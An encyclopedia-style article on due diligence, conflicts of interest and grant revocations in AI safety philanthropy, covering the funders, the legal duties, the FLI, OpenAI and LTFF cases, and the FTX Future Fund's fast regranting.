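# Grantmaking controversies in AI safety philanthropy: due diligence failures and grant revocations

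## How AI safety grants are made, and how they can be stopped

AI safety philanthropy is the private funding of work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe. The money pays for technical research, policy institutes, training programmes and media projects. Much of it comes from donors who see AI as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Many of the funders came from the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar.

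A small number of foundations, funds and wealthy donors supply most philanthropic funding for AI safety, and several have made or promised grants they later regretted. In the best-known case, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, told a Swedish foundation in August 2022 that it intended to give it $100,000. It withdrew in November after concluding that the newspaper run by the same people was extremist. A funder's options at that point depend on how far the grant has progressed and what the two sides have signed.

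### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest whose figures are often estimates, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving in this area at $409 million over 232 grants. Coefficient Giving has allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks for 2026. Single grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. The organization's staff find most grantees through their own research, though it also runs open calls.

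The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), founded in 2019, recommends grants but does not pay them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed most of them, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. Part-time evaluators called recommenders score the applicants. Twelve people did this in 2025, three of them anonymously, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. SFF recommended $34 million across 88 grants that year and $63 million across 115 in its main round of 2026.

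The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of the donor-supported EA Funds, was a well-known place for individuals and very new projects to apply. It gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, typically in grants of $10,000 to $150,000, but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF*, by one of the fund's managers, lists legal complexity among the reasons. Many of the grants that most excited the managers, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy, also created the most legal risk for the charity behind the fund. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million of the LTFF's money.

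The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons and also funds others' work. It made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, and it now accepts unsolicited requests only through one programme for people who make media about AI safety. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. Manifund estimates that about $60 million of this money went to AI safety in 2025.

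Manifund, founded in 2023, is a platform where applicants post their proposals in public. It has about two full-time staff and is best known for regranting, which means giving a budget to individuals who choose grantees on the funder's behalf. About $6 million passed through it in 2025, and $7 million in the first ten months of 2026.

### One grant, from application to final report

In an invented example, four researchers in Lisbon have set up a small non-profit association and ask a US private foundation (a charity usually funded by one donor or family) for $100,000 to test AI models for a year. The sum is ordinary. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants between $63,000 and $500,000, including one of $100,000 to a British think tank.

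The application is not binding, so the association can take its plan elsewhere, and the foundation owes it at most a reply. A funder's structure rules out some applicants before this stage. For example, SFF cannot recommend money for an independent researcher who lacks a fiscal sponsor, which is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status.

The next step is vetting, the first assessment of the applicant and the proposal, which takes place before the funder decides it wants to give. An evaluator reads the plan, may call a reference, and considers whether the work matters and whether these four people can do it. The foundation can turn them down at this point without giving a reason.

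When a funder's board approves a grant, the decision is internal until the applicant is told, and until then the board can reverse it without breaking its word. Boards often leave these decisions to staff. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, allows this, but in *Making grants to charities and other organisations* it advises trustees against delegating high-risk or novel decisions and holds them responsible for whatever they do delegate.

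The foundation then tells the applicant that it plans to make the grant, often in an informal email. Sometimes the applicant asks for a letter of intent, a written statement of that plan, usually sent before the binding contract. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) mentions both practices and describes the institute's letter as neither binding nor intended to bind. Letters of intent are usually understood this way, but US courts sometimes enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. The applicant may, for example, hire a programmer or turn down another donor because of the letter. The foundation can still withdraw at this stage, but it will disappoint people who have its plan in writing.

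In this example, due diligence comes after the letter. It consists of checks on an applicant's identity, legal status, record, finances and associations before money is committed. The foundation asks Lisbon for its registration, statutes, accounts and the names of its board. For grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends, whoever pays the grant does the checks. SFF tells charities to expect their money within about 20 business days of approval, but warns that checks by a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts) can add one to three months. Companies go through background checks that take about as long.

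Other funders order the steps differently. At the charity behind Manifund, the grantee signs an agreement before the charity reviews whether the grant is legal, of public benefit and in line with its mission and values, according to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*. The order affects how easily a funder can withdraw. If the foundation discovers a serious problem with the Lisbon group before sending the letter, it can decline the application. If it discovers the problem a month later, it has to break a promise, and after the agreement is signed it may face a contract dispute.

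The grant agreement is that contract. It sets the grant's purpose, conditions and payment, and it binds both sides. Lisbon must spend the money on the tests and report on them, and the foundation must pay. Once the agreement is in place, the foundation needs a ground for stopping the grant, and the safest ground is one written into the agreement. The Charity Commission therefore tells funders to set out in advance any terms that would cause them to terminate. If the agreement mentions only misuse of money, the foundation has little basis for stopping the grant when a director spends the money correctly but publishes racist essays.

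Suppose the foundation pays $50,000 on signature and holds back $50,000 until a report at six months. If the Lisbon association breaks the terms, the foundation can keep the second half, but it recovers the first half only if the association returns it or a court orders it to. Some commitments delay payment further. Under the scheme described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, an organisation receives its matching money only after SFF has verified the outside donations.

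The last stage is reporting. A single report at the end may be enough for a small, low-risk grant, but a funder with more at stake can ask for invoices or reports at agreed milestones. SFF generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, and leaves any reporting requirements to the entity that paid it.

### Rejection, withdrawal, termination, non-renewal and clawback

News reports tend to call a grant cancelled or revoked whether the funder withdrew an offer, ended an agreement or cancelled unpaid money. "Revocation" is a fair general term for all three, but it doesn't specify what the funder had promised or whether it had paid anything.

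| Outcome | What the funder had committed | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Nothing | None moves |
| Withdrawal of an offer | A stated intention, with no signed contract | None moves under that offer |
| Termination of an agreement | A signed contract | Unpaid instalments stop |
| Non-renewal | A contract that has run its course | The grantee keeps the old grant and gets no new one |
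| Clawback | Money already paid | Some or all of it returns, by agreement or through a court |

In January 2023, the news site Vice wrote that the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) "grant agreement was immediately revoked". FLI objected, correctly, that it had never issued an agreement. Its own description of the proposal as "rejected" is also incomplete, because FLI had already sent a letter of intent and so, by the definitions above, withdrew an offer.

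A recipient can be in two of these situations at once. On October 3, 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation for the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth that it had published three days earlier, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable. He had already received a speculation grant, a faster kind that SFF arranges outside its main rounds, so the withdrawal affected only the remainder.

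Non-renewal is the hardest of the five for outsiders to interpret. A funder may leave because its strategy has changed, because the grantee has found richer backers, or because the funder has learned something it prefers not to publish. *A governance and transparency checklist for donors* suggests that prospective donors ask the organisation what changed if a significant institutional funder no longer supports it. The organisation has the most reason to give a flattering answer, so a call to the former funder is more informative.

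A grantee can face a clawback without having done anything wrong. When a donor goes bankrupt, the people managing the bankruptcy can sometimes demand past gifts back to repay creditors.

### What the law requires before and after payment

A US charity that funds an outside group must be able to show that the money served charitable purposes. The IRS guide *IRC Section 4945(h)* cites a 1968 ruling as the standard for grants not covered by a stricter rule. Under that ruling, a charity may fund a group that lacks charitable status if the charity keeps control and discretion over the money and records how it is used.

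Private foundations must also exercise expenditure responsibility over grants to organisations other than public charities, with a few exceptions, or pay a penalty tax. This means making reasonable efforts and having adequate procedures to ensure that the grantee spends the grant solely on its purpose, to obtain full reports from the grantee, and to report in detail to the IRS. Failing at any one of these makes the grant taxable.

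The duty begins with a pre-grant inquiry, which the IRS calls "limited". It should cover the identity, history and experience of the organisation and its managers, and whatever is known or readily available about its activities and practices. It has to be "complete enough to give a reasonable person assurance" that the grantee will use the money properly. An officer of the grantee must also sign a commitment to repay anything spent on other purposes, to report every year, to keep its books open to the funder and not to use the grant for lobbying or election campaigns. If the grantee diverts funds anyway, the foundation can still satisfy the rules by suspending payments and taking reasonable steps to recover the money, which gives it a tax reason of its own to attempt a clawback.

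Because the Lisbon association is foreign and has no charity ruling from the IRS, the foundation can either exercise expenditure responsibility or obtain an equivalency determination, a good-faith finding that the association would qualify as a US public charity. The IRS requires a lawyer, accountant or enrolled agent (a federally licensed tax adviser) to make that finding, and a foundation can generally rely on the written advice for two consecutive tax periods. If the foundation takes neither option, the whole $100,000 is a taxable expenditure. Managers who knowingly approved the grant can also be taxed, and correcting the error means recovering as much of the money as possible.

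To comply with sanctions law, grantmakers also check names against government lists. The IRS described one foundation's plan for foreign grants, in which the foundation had checked every officer and director of its grantees against the US Treasury's sanctions list. The Charity Commission's *Due diligence and monitoring* (2016) directs British charities to the UK Treasury's financial sanctions list and a Home Office list.

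British guidance is broader. The Charity Commission's *Due diligence monitoring and end use of funds* (2011) gives trustees three principles: know your donor, know your beneficiaries, and know your partner. Under this guidance, trustees should check more where the risk is greater, and the assets they must protect include the charity's reputation. In extreme cases, trustees who took no reasonable steps may have to repay a loss themselves. The supporting paperwork is mostly factual. A form in the Commission's *Know your partner* toolkit has boxes for trustees' names and addresses, legal status, founding date and registration. But a checklist in the same toolkit also includes a question about whether a partner's aims and values are compatible with the charity's own.

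That question is an exception. The legal minimum on both sides of the Atlantic is to check whether an organisation is what it claims to be and whether it will spend the money as agreed, with little attention to character or ideology. The Swedish body that received FLI's letter of intent was a lawful non-profit foundation. An inquiry into its "activities and practices" might well reveal what its leaders had published, if the investigator read the newspaper, but the American rule directs the investigator to look for signs of misspent money.

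### Three kinds of questionable grant

Critics use "bad grant" for complaints that have little in common, and a check designed for one of them can miss the others entirely.

Some complaints are about a recipient's objectionable conduct or views, even though the work may be competent and the accounts in order. Registration papers don't show such problems, so the funder has to read what the applicant has written and talk to people who have dealt with them. Doing this before signing matters most in these cases, because a grant is hard to revoke when the grantee keeps every term of the agreement.

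Other recipients deliver nothing. A funder has a claim to money that a grantee spent on something else, but usually not to money that supported four people through a year of honest work that produced nothing useful. It may not even regard such a grant as a mistake. Many AI safety funders practise hits-based giving, which means they accept that most grants will achieve little because they expect a few very large successes to make up for the rest. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises that the LTFF's successor will offer funding that is "tolerant of failure". *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for Manifund's programme, supports the approach with the example of Timaeus, a research group that started on $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later merged into an organisation that won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. A success like that can justify many failed grants,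 but it doesn't show which of them were reasonable bets and which had problems that a phone call would have exposed.

A conflict of interest arises on the funder's side, when someone who helps choose the recipient is also its employee, friend, relative or business partner. The recipient may still be excellent, so investigating it more closely does not help much. The funder has to disclose the tie and keep the person out of the decision, or remove the benefit. The LTFF removed the benefit when it closed and sent about $2 million through Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform founded by Oliver Habryka, who was also involved in the LTFF. The platform agreed to waive its usual 5% fee, which would have been roughly $100,000.

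## 2015 to 2021: Early grants and reliance on personal trust

In 2015 the AI safety field consisted of a few hundred people, most of whom knew one another or had a friend in common. The field was so new that hardly any applicants had a track record in it. Funders therefore relied heavily on the opinions of people they trusted when assessing applicants, for both small grants to individuals and multimillion-dollar grants.

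### The 2015 research competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began its grantmaking in a fairly conventional way. In the first half of 2015 it invited proposals for research on keeping AI systems robust and beneficial, a panel reviewed them in two rounds, and 37 projects received money. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, partly because it hoped a potential funder would get a say in the selection.

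Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, joined the Future of Life Institute's review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Ten advanced, and Open Philanthropy's impression was that they would not have without him. Four of the ten won grants, so one trusted adviser may have determined about a tenth of the final grants.

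The review rests mainly on the impressions of Howie Lempel, who had been Open Philanthropy's contact for the competition, and Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run it before becoming Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI. Dewey thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It probably would not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. About eight of the 37 projects had ranked below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy contributed its money. Judging by their own first-year reports, six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel believed the results justified the money but was less sure they justified the substantial time he had spent.

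Open Philanthropy also became more worried about proposals in which researchers present work they would have done anyway as AI safety research. Financial checks cannot catch this, since the money does go to research. A funder has to understand the work well enough to tell whether it addresses AI safety, or know the applicants well enough to judge what they care about.

Funding people already committed to the cause raises fewer doubts about their motives, but the grants may make less difference. Eight of the grants went to people or organisations in the EA community that Open Philanthropy considered somewhat likely to pursue similar projects even without the competition.

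### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest defence of relying on trusted people in *Hits-based giving* (2016). He argued that a funder should accept grants with a more than 90% chance of failure if the possible success is large enough. He compared two hypothetical $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them.

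He expected the risky kind to do better fairly often. Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or persuade voters, so they can back ideas that governments and investors avoid. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, often credited with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He conceded in a footnote that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since the failures of the same period are less famous.

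Open Philanthropy set aside several ordinary rules of prudent giving. It did not require strong evidence or expert consensus. Strong evidence is expensive to produce, so ideas that have it have usually attracted other funders already, and the same is true of ideas that experts agree on. Open Philanthropy still wanted to know what experts thought, and regarded it as a bad sign if none of them agreed with an idea. It also did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because staff might then avoid good grants that were hard to explain.

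Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to friendships. He lived with people who shared his interest in effective giving, and they were among those whose judgement he valued most. Asking friends not to advise him or apply for money would have cut him off from some of his best sources of ideas. Where a few projects account for most of the impact, missing one could do more harm than making several biased decisions. He acknowledged a "greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity in such cases. Open Philanthropy tried to reduce this risk by disclosing connections to decision-makers, seeking out the best counter-arguments and consulting staff who had no ties to the applicant.

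The approach also concentrates power, so few colleagues are in a position to object if a leader or programme officer misjudges a friend. Karnofsky thought a compromise among many people was likely to be defensible but seldom extraordinary, so he wanted the best-informed staff member to decide, with less scrutiny from above as trust grew. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) confirmed that the process deliberately gave major weight to individual leaders and programme officers.

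A more general objection is that funders can use hits-based giving to excuse any failed grant. Suppose that one in ten of a good funder's grants succeeds, and one in fifty of a poor funder's. A single failure hardly distinguishes them, since 90% of the good funder's grants fail and 98% of the poor funder's do. Even after ten grants, the good funder has a 35% chance of having no successes. After 37 grants, the size of FLI's competition, that chance is 2% for the good funder and 47% for the poor one. A long record can therefore separate good judgement from bad, but only if somebody counts the successes. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count them and offered $1,500 to get it done.

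Karnofsky replied that a funder's conduct can be judged without waiting for the results. He distinguished a hits-based approach from arrogance by whether funders admit their uncertainty, work hard to understand the case against their ideas, and keep to common-sense ethics, including honesty. By that standard, a grant made on a whim is a mistake even if it succeeds, and a funder can't defend it by saying that most grants fail.

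This is a good answer for people inside the organisation, who can see how a decision was made. Outsiders depend on what the funder publishes, and Open Philanthropy had already said that its write-ups would often leave readers unsure. In August 2017 it also stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funded. The example of the two $1 million grants is also limited because its worst outcome is zero, though Karnofsky did advise funders to consider how much damage a misguided project could do. The potential damage matters more than the failure rate when a grant goes to a company building the technology that the funder fears.

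### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory less than two years old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes the money as secondary to a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

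Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few industrial laboratories trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. Open Philanthropy expected that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. A position inside OpenAI would also help Open Philanthropy respond to events that nobody could plan for in 2017. OpenAI had other sources of money, so the grant would not make it dependent on one donor.

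When OpenAI launched, it emphasized distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected that new disagreements might arise. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about possible funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant, which was much larger than those it had recommended to other groups working on AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave some reasons for the difference but wrote that communicating its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult."

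The disclosures at the end of the page have since attracted the most attention. Dario Amodei, who had sat on FLI's panel, and Paul Christiano were by then researchers at OpenAI. Both were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure did not make the decision independent. It had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. However, it also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding.

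Criticism started within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI hardly needed the money and that the two organisations were really exchanging approval, with OpenAI gaining the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk.

The criticism grew as OpenAI changed. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Karnofsky later left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch the rival company Anthropic. Anthropic's financial ties to Coefficient Giving became a separate controversy. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Critics concluded that the board seat had given Open Philanthropy little lasting control.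 They also argued that the grant had helped OpenAI advance the technology Open Philanthropy was worried about, and had encouraged safety-minded people to work there. Some thought this was foreseeable in 2017 because companies seldom turn down large profits to keep a founding promise.

Dustin Moskovitz, who funded the grant, rejects the idea that it helped create OpenAI. After reviewing messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought that with less money, OpenAI would most likely have raised funds and created its for-profit arm sooner, and he hoped that taking part had slowed the race. On the board, Karnofsky had pressed the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, although Moskovitz acknowledged that one member's influence is hard to establish.

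In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter replied that the money could have mattered even if OpenAI already existed. The commenter compared ambitious AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those numbers, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough, but adds almost nothing to the chance for a laboratory that already has $1 billion.

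Much therefore depends on how much money OpenAI had. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad and pointed to the "up to $1B" that the original funders had promised. They seem to have given much less. KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI put Musk's early contribution at $38 million and named him as the non-profit's main funder. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was substantial by comparison, though OpenAI might have raised it elsewhere. If the money was unimportant, Hoffman's point is stronger, because the endorsement was then a larger part of what Open Philanthropy gave.

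Other defenders still consider the price reasonable for a board seat at what became a leading AI company. They think the mistake came later, when people concerned about safety lost their places on the board. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the strongest evidence about Karnofsky's influence would be in the board's private discussions.

Open Philanthropy had no equity in OpenAI, and once it had paid the last instalment it had nothing left to withhold. Musk sued over OpenAI's shift toward commercial business, but an advisory jury sided with the company and the judge dismissed his claims, KTVU reported. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business under a structure agreed in October 2025. Christiano has since joined its board and safety committee.

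### EA Grants and the cost of checking small projects

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the EA movement, set up EA Grants for people who needed only a few thousand pounds, sums too small for Open Philanthropy to notice. CEA received 722 applications, far more than it had expected, and chose 22 people to fund. It allocated £369,924 and kept the rest of its £500,000 budget for grantees who performed well.

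Three staff members rejected 413 applicants on a first reading. They scored the others on their record, values and plans, and interviewed 63. Most had three ten-minute interviews, but candidates the staff knew well had only one. The centre cared more about shared values than about a well-defined plan, because it could not supervise grantees closely once they had the money.

Many of the best applicants came from the staff's own circle, so conflicts of interest were common, and one member of the assessment team was also an applicant. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed the approach in Karnofsky's essay and managed the conflicts instead of refusing to fund friends. It hid applicants' names in the first two rounds, replaced interviewers who had declared a tie to an applicant, and kept the assessor who had applied out of all discussion of his own case. These protections were stronger than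 disclosure alone, but staff could see the names again at the interviews, where they adjusted the scores.

The round took about 740 staff hours, with another 100 expected for follow-up. The centre calculated that it had distributed £600 per hour of work, compared with roughly £20,000 at Open Philanthropy. Its figure is correct only if the whole £500,000 is divided by all 840 hours. Counting only the money it had allocated gives about £440 per hour.

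Most of the gap comes from the size of the grants rather than from inefficiency. The centre spent about 34 hours for each grant it made, including the time to turn down 700 other applicants. An Open Philanthropy employee guessed that a grant there took between 13 and 75 hours. The effort per grant was similar, but the centre's average grant was only about £17,000. If staff time costs £40 an hour, 34 hours cost about £1,350, which is 8% of a £17,000 grant but less than 0.3% of a £500,000 one.

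Calling two referees and reading an applicant's old articles might take a day whatever the grant's size, so each extra check on a small grant takes more staff time per dollar awarded. A funder of small projects can spend that time, make fewer grants, or rely on what its staff already know about applicants, which takes no extra time. Part of the 740 hours went into building a system that later rounds could reuse, and the centre expected those rounds to take a fraction of the time.

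The Centre for Effective Altruism acknowledged that it had advertised the programme late and confusingly and had underestimated demand, which left less time for each application than it wanted. It also acknowledged that it had been slow to tell applicants about delays. It had invited people to apply for educational expenses, then found that its charitable objects did not allow it to pay them, a legal question it could have settled before opening the round. Even so, it estimated that about a quarter of the projects would not have happened at all without the programme.

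### The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round

The LTFF faced the same problem with other people's donations. In April 2019 its managers, who were volunteers with other jobs, recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 from almost 100 applications. CEA, which housed the fund, had to check that the grants fitted its charitable objects and were practical to pay, but it left the managers to judge the applicants.

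The managers published their reasons at unusual length, including their doubts. Oliver Habryka wrote many of the explanations, and readers responded with well over a hundred comments. Several grants went to individuals for independent research, based on conversations with a manager or recommendations from people the managers trusted. One manager recommended a former co-founder of his own company and said so in the write-up. Researchers at another AI safety organisation were to assess the quality of that work.

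The grant that drew the most ridicule was $28,000 to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan novel by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, to about 650 participants in two mathematics olympiads. Habryka argued that these were exceptionally able teenagers, still free to choose a career, and that the novel teaches scientific and quantitative thinking in an engaging way. He did not know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of him, which he called the weakest part of the argument. The applicant's work with groups that had run similar projects reassured him, as did the limited harm a book could do.

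Critics found no evidence that the grant was among the best uses of $28,000. The novel cost up to $43 a set, more than several introductions to effective altruism, and a link to a free lecture might have worked as well. Others worried about how the grant would look. Habryka answered that fund managers should back what they believe will do the most good and explain as much as they can, even when they cannot share all their evidence with strangers. Supporters added that the olympiad organisers had read the novel and liked it, but might not have accepted a book promoting a movement. Habryka had thought about who would read the book and what could go wrong, though these arguments did not show that the plan would work.

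The more serious complaint was about funding insiders. The managers recommended $20,000 for a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that runs workshops on reasoning, who had left after burning out and wanted a year to try new projects. One commenter saw a risk of creating sinecures for members of the San Francisco Bay Area community. Habryka had in effect addressed this when he set out his conditions, saying that people he trusted spoke well of her work and that he was unlikely to support a renewal without an exciting new project.

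He also backed a $150,000 grant to CFAR itself, despite writing that it had lost some of its best staff and was struggling to attract others. He later added a disclosure that CFAR gave operational support to LessWrong, the forum he ran, through an arrangement that technically made him a CFAR employee. He said that LessWrong raised its own money and did its own hiring, and that he felt no pressure to spare CFAR from criticism. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether someone with a conflict of interest should help decide on CFAR's grant.

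When a reader asked why promising applicants had been turned down, Habryka said that he sometimes lacked the time to assess them, which was probably why the list of grantees favoured people the managers had dealt with before. He said applicants did not have to know a manager personally, noting that he had never interacted directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote up. But most applicants had at least a mutual acquaintance with someone on the team, and a recommendation from a trusted person mattered a lot.

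One critic thought that managers without time to vet strangers should not have the job, and suggested judging proposals without seeing applicants' names. Habryka estimated that properly vetting an unknown applicant took at least five hours and often ten, for interviews, references and a closer reading of the plan. He expected the average grant made without this vetting to do more harm than good. Vetting everyone who deserved it would have added hundreds of hours to a round that lasted about a month. He also put the administrative cost of a grant at roughly $2,000, a fifth of the fund's $10,000 minimum.

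Other commenters proposed spending about 5% of the fund on staff to handle applications and follow-up questions. That would have paid for some of the missing checks, and Habryka was open to hiring part-time help. Supporters of the round pointed out that greater caution also had drawbacks. By one reader's count, neither individual donors nor larger foundations would have found 20 of the 23 grants, and supporting unfamiliar projects was much of the reason for having the fund. A similar argument arose over the fund's 2022 grant for a video game.

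The managers had even less time to check the results of their grants. Habryka planned to look closely at grantees' past results when they applied for more money, which he expected many to do. Grantees who never reapplied could escape that review, even if they had done nothing useful.

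## 2022 to 2025: The FTX Future Fund's fast grants and the recovery of its money

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) lacked the time to vet strangers. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which was much richer, tried to get around that problem by letting more than 100 other people choose grantees and usually approving their choices within three days. It made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months. In November FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that financed the fund, went bankrupt, and grantees learned that the money they had received might belong to the exchange's customers.

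### Open calls and regrantors

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX, supplied most of the fund's money. Three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said they planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle give up to $1 billion. They promised to respond quickly and to ask applicants only for information they needed. The team had four members: Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the philosopher William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan.

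The fund opened its call for applications on February 28 and closed it three weeks later. Applicants had to ask for at least $100,000, with no upper limit. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and supported 69 of them, or 4%. Beckstead and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the fund roughly met its goal of deciding most cases within 14 days, though about 12% of applications took longer.

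At that pace the team could not have looked closely at every application that warranted it. The first reviewers thought 20% of applications, about 340, warranted fairly close consideration. At Oliver Habryka's minimum of five hours per unknown applicant, vetting this group would have taken 1,700 hours, while four people working 40 hours a week have 320 hours in two weeks. Outside experts and advisers helped, and many of the applicants who interested the team were not strangers. Most came from the EA community or already worked in the fund's areas of interest, although the fund had hoped to attract founders from outside.

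The fund preferred regranting and set aside more than $100 million for a trial of about six months. According to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), regrantors had to find their own grantees, handle all communication with them and ensure the quality of their own work. The programme began with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by June, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Over 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget.

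When a regrantor recommended a grant, the fund's default was to approve it unless screening found a problem. Staff looked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community, and checked that the grant fitted the fund's charitable mission and tax status. They usually finished within 72 hours. They approved one grant within 24 hours so that a law graduate could take up biosecurity research before a law firm's offer expired.

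These checks depended heavily on what the regrantor knew and chose to report. A regrantor's friend could look as good on paper as a stranger the regrantor had spent a week investigating. The fund also encouraged regrantors to recommend more grants by basing their pay partly on volume. To balance this, it considered the quality of the grants and paid extra if it later funded the same projects itself. More than half the regrantors had made no grants by June, so the payments hardly caused a general rush.

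| Route | Grants and investments | Amount | AI grants and investments | AI amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The amounts are rounded, so they do not add up exactly. Staff decided where more than half of the money went, including $15 million for Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). But in AI, regrantors accounted for almost four-fifths of the grants. A later count from the fund's public database found about $32 million in AI safety grants by August 2022, though this may be too high because the fund may not have paid every grant it listed.

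Beckstead and his colleagues were pleased with the results. They thought they would probably have made about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, even without deferring to the regrantors. Few recommendations had looked harmful. The team was judging projects that had barely started, and it planned a more systematic review for October.

### Warnings about speed and easy money

Some readers raised concerns from the beginning. One warned in March 2022 that a small team judging short proposals quickly would tend to favour famous applicants and institutions. Another thought that three weeks was too short for people with full-time jobs outside the movement to develop a good idea, and that the disappointing response from outsiders therefore proved little. A third proposed that, a few years later, the fund compare projects just above and just below its cut-off to find out what its money had achieved.

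Readers also disagreed about the fund's decision to keep its list of regrantors private. Secrecy made favouritism harder to detect and left outsiders with nobody to approach. But a public list would have exposed regrantors to constant flattery and to proposals written to suit their known tastes. It would also have let applicants rejected by most regrantors keep looking for one who would say yes. One commenter suggested that regrantors publish anonymous descriptions of what they wanted to fund, with an application form.

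In the autumn of 2022, Trevor Klee, who ran a small drug company, argued more broadly that the large sums were changing effective altruism from a movement whose members expected to give money into one whose members expected to receive it. He asked why a young person would negotiate the price of mosquito nets for $40,000 if they could earn $500,000 writing essays. Many of his examples came from a grants competition run by Clearer Thinking, which had published its finalists' proposals.

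An organizer of a prediction contest on those proposals, who admitted to being biased, replied that other funders' applications probably looked much the same but stayed private, and that applicants tended to request more than they expected to get. The organizer also argued that a funder that never backed a bad-looking project was being too cautious, citing Holden Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving. A member of the Clearer Thinking team complained that Klee had misdescribed several projects and implied without good reason that some applicants were grifters.

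Others replied that if transformative AI might arrive soon, funders had to spend quickly and accept some waste. A former manager of AI research at DARPA, the US military's research agency, thought humanity was spending far too little on AI risk and should try anything that might work. Klee answered that the size of a problem does not guarantee that more spending will help. A small team that is making good progress can be slowed by bureaucracy after its superiors give it a lot more money and people.

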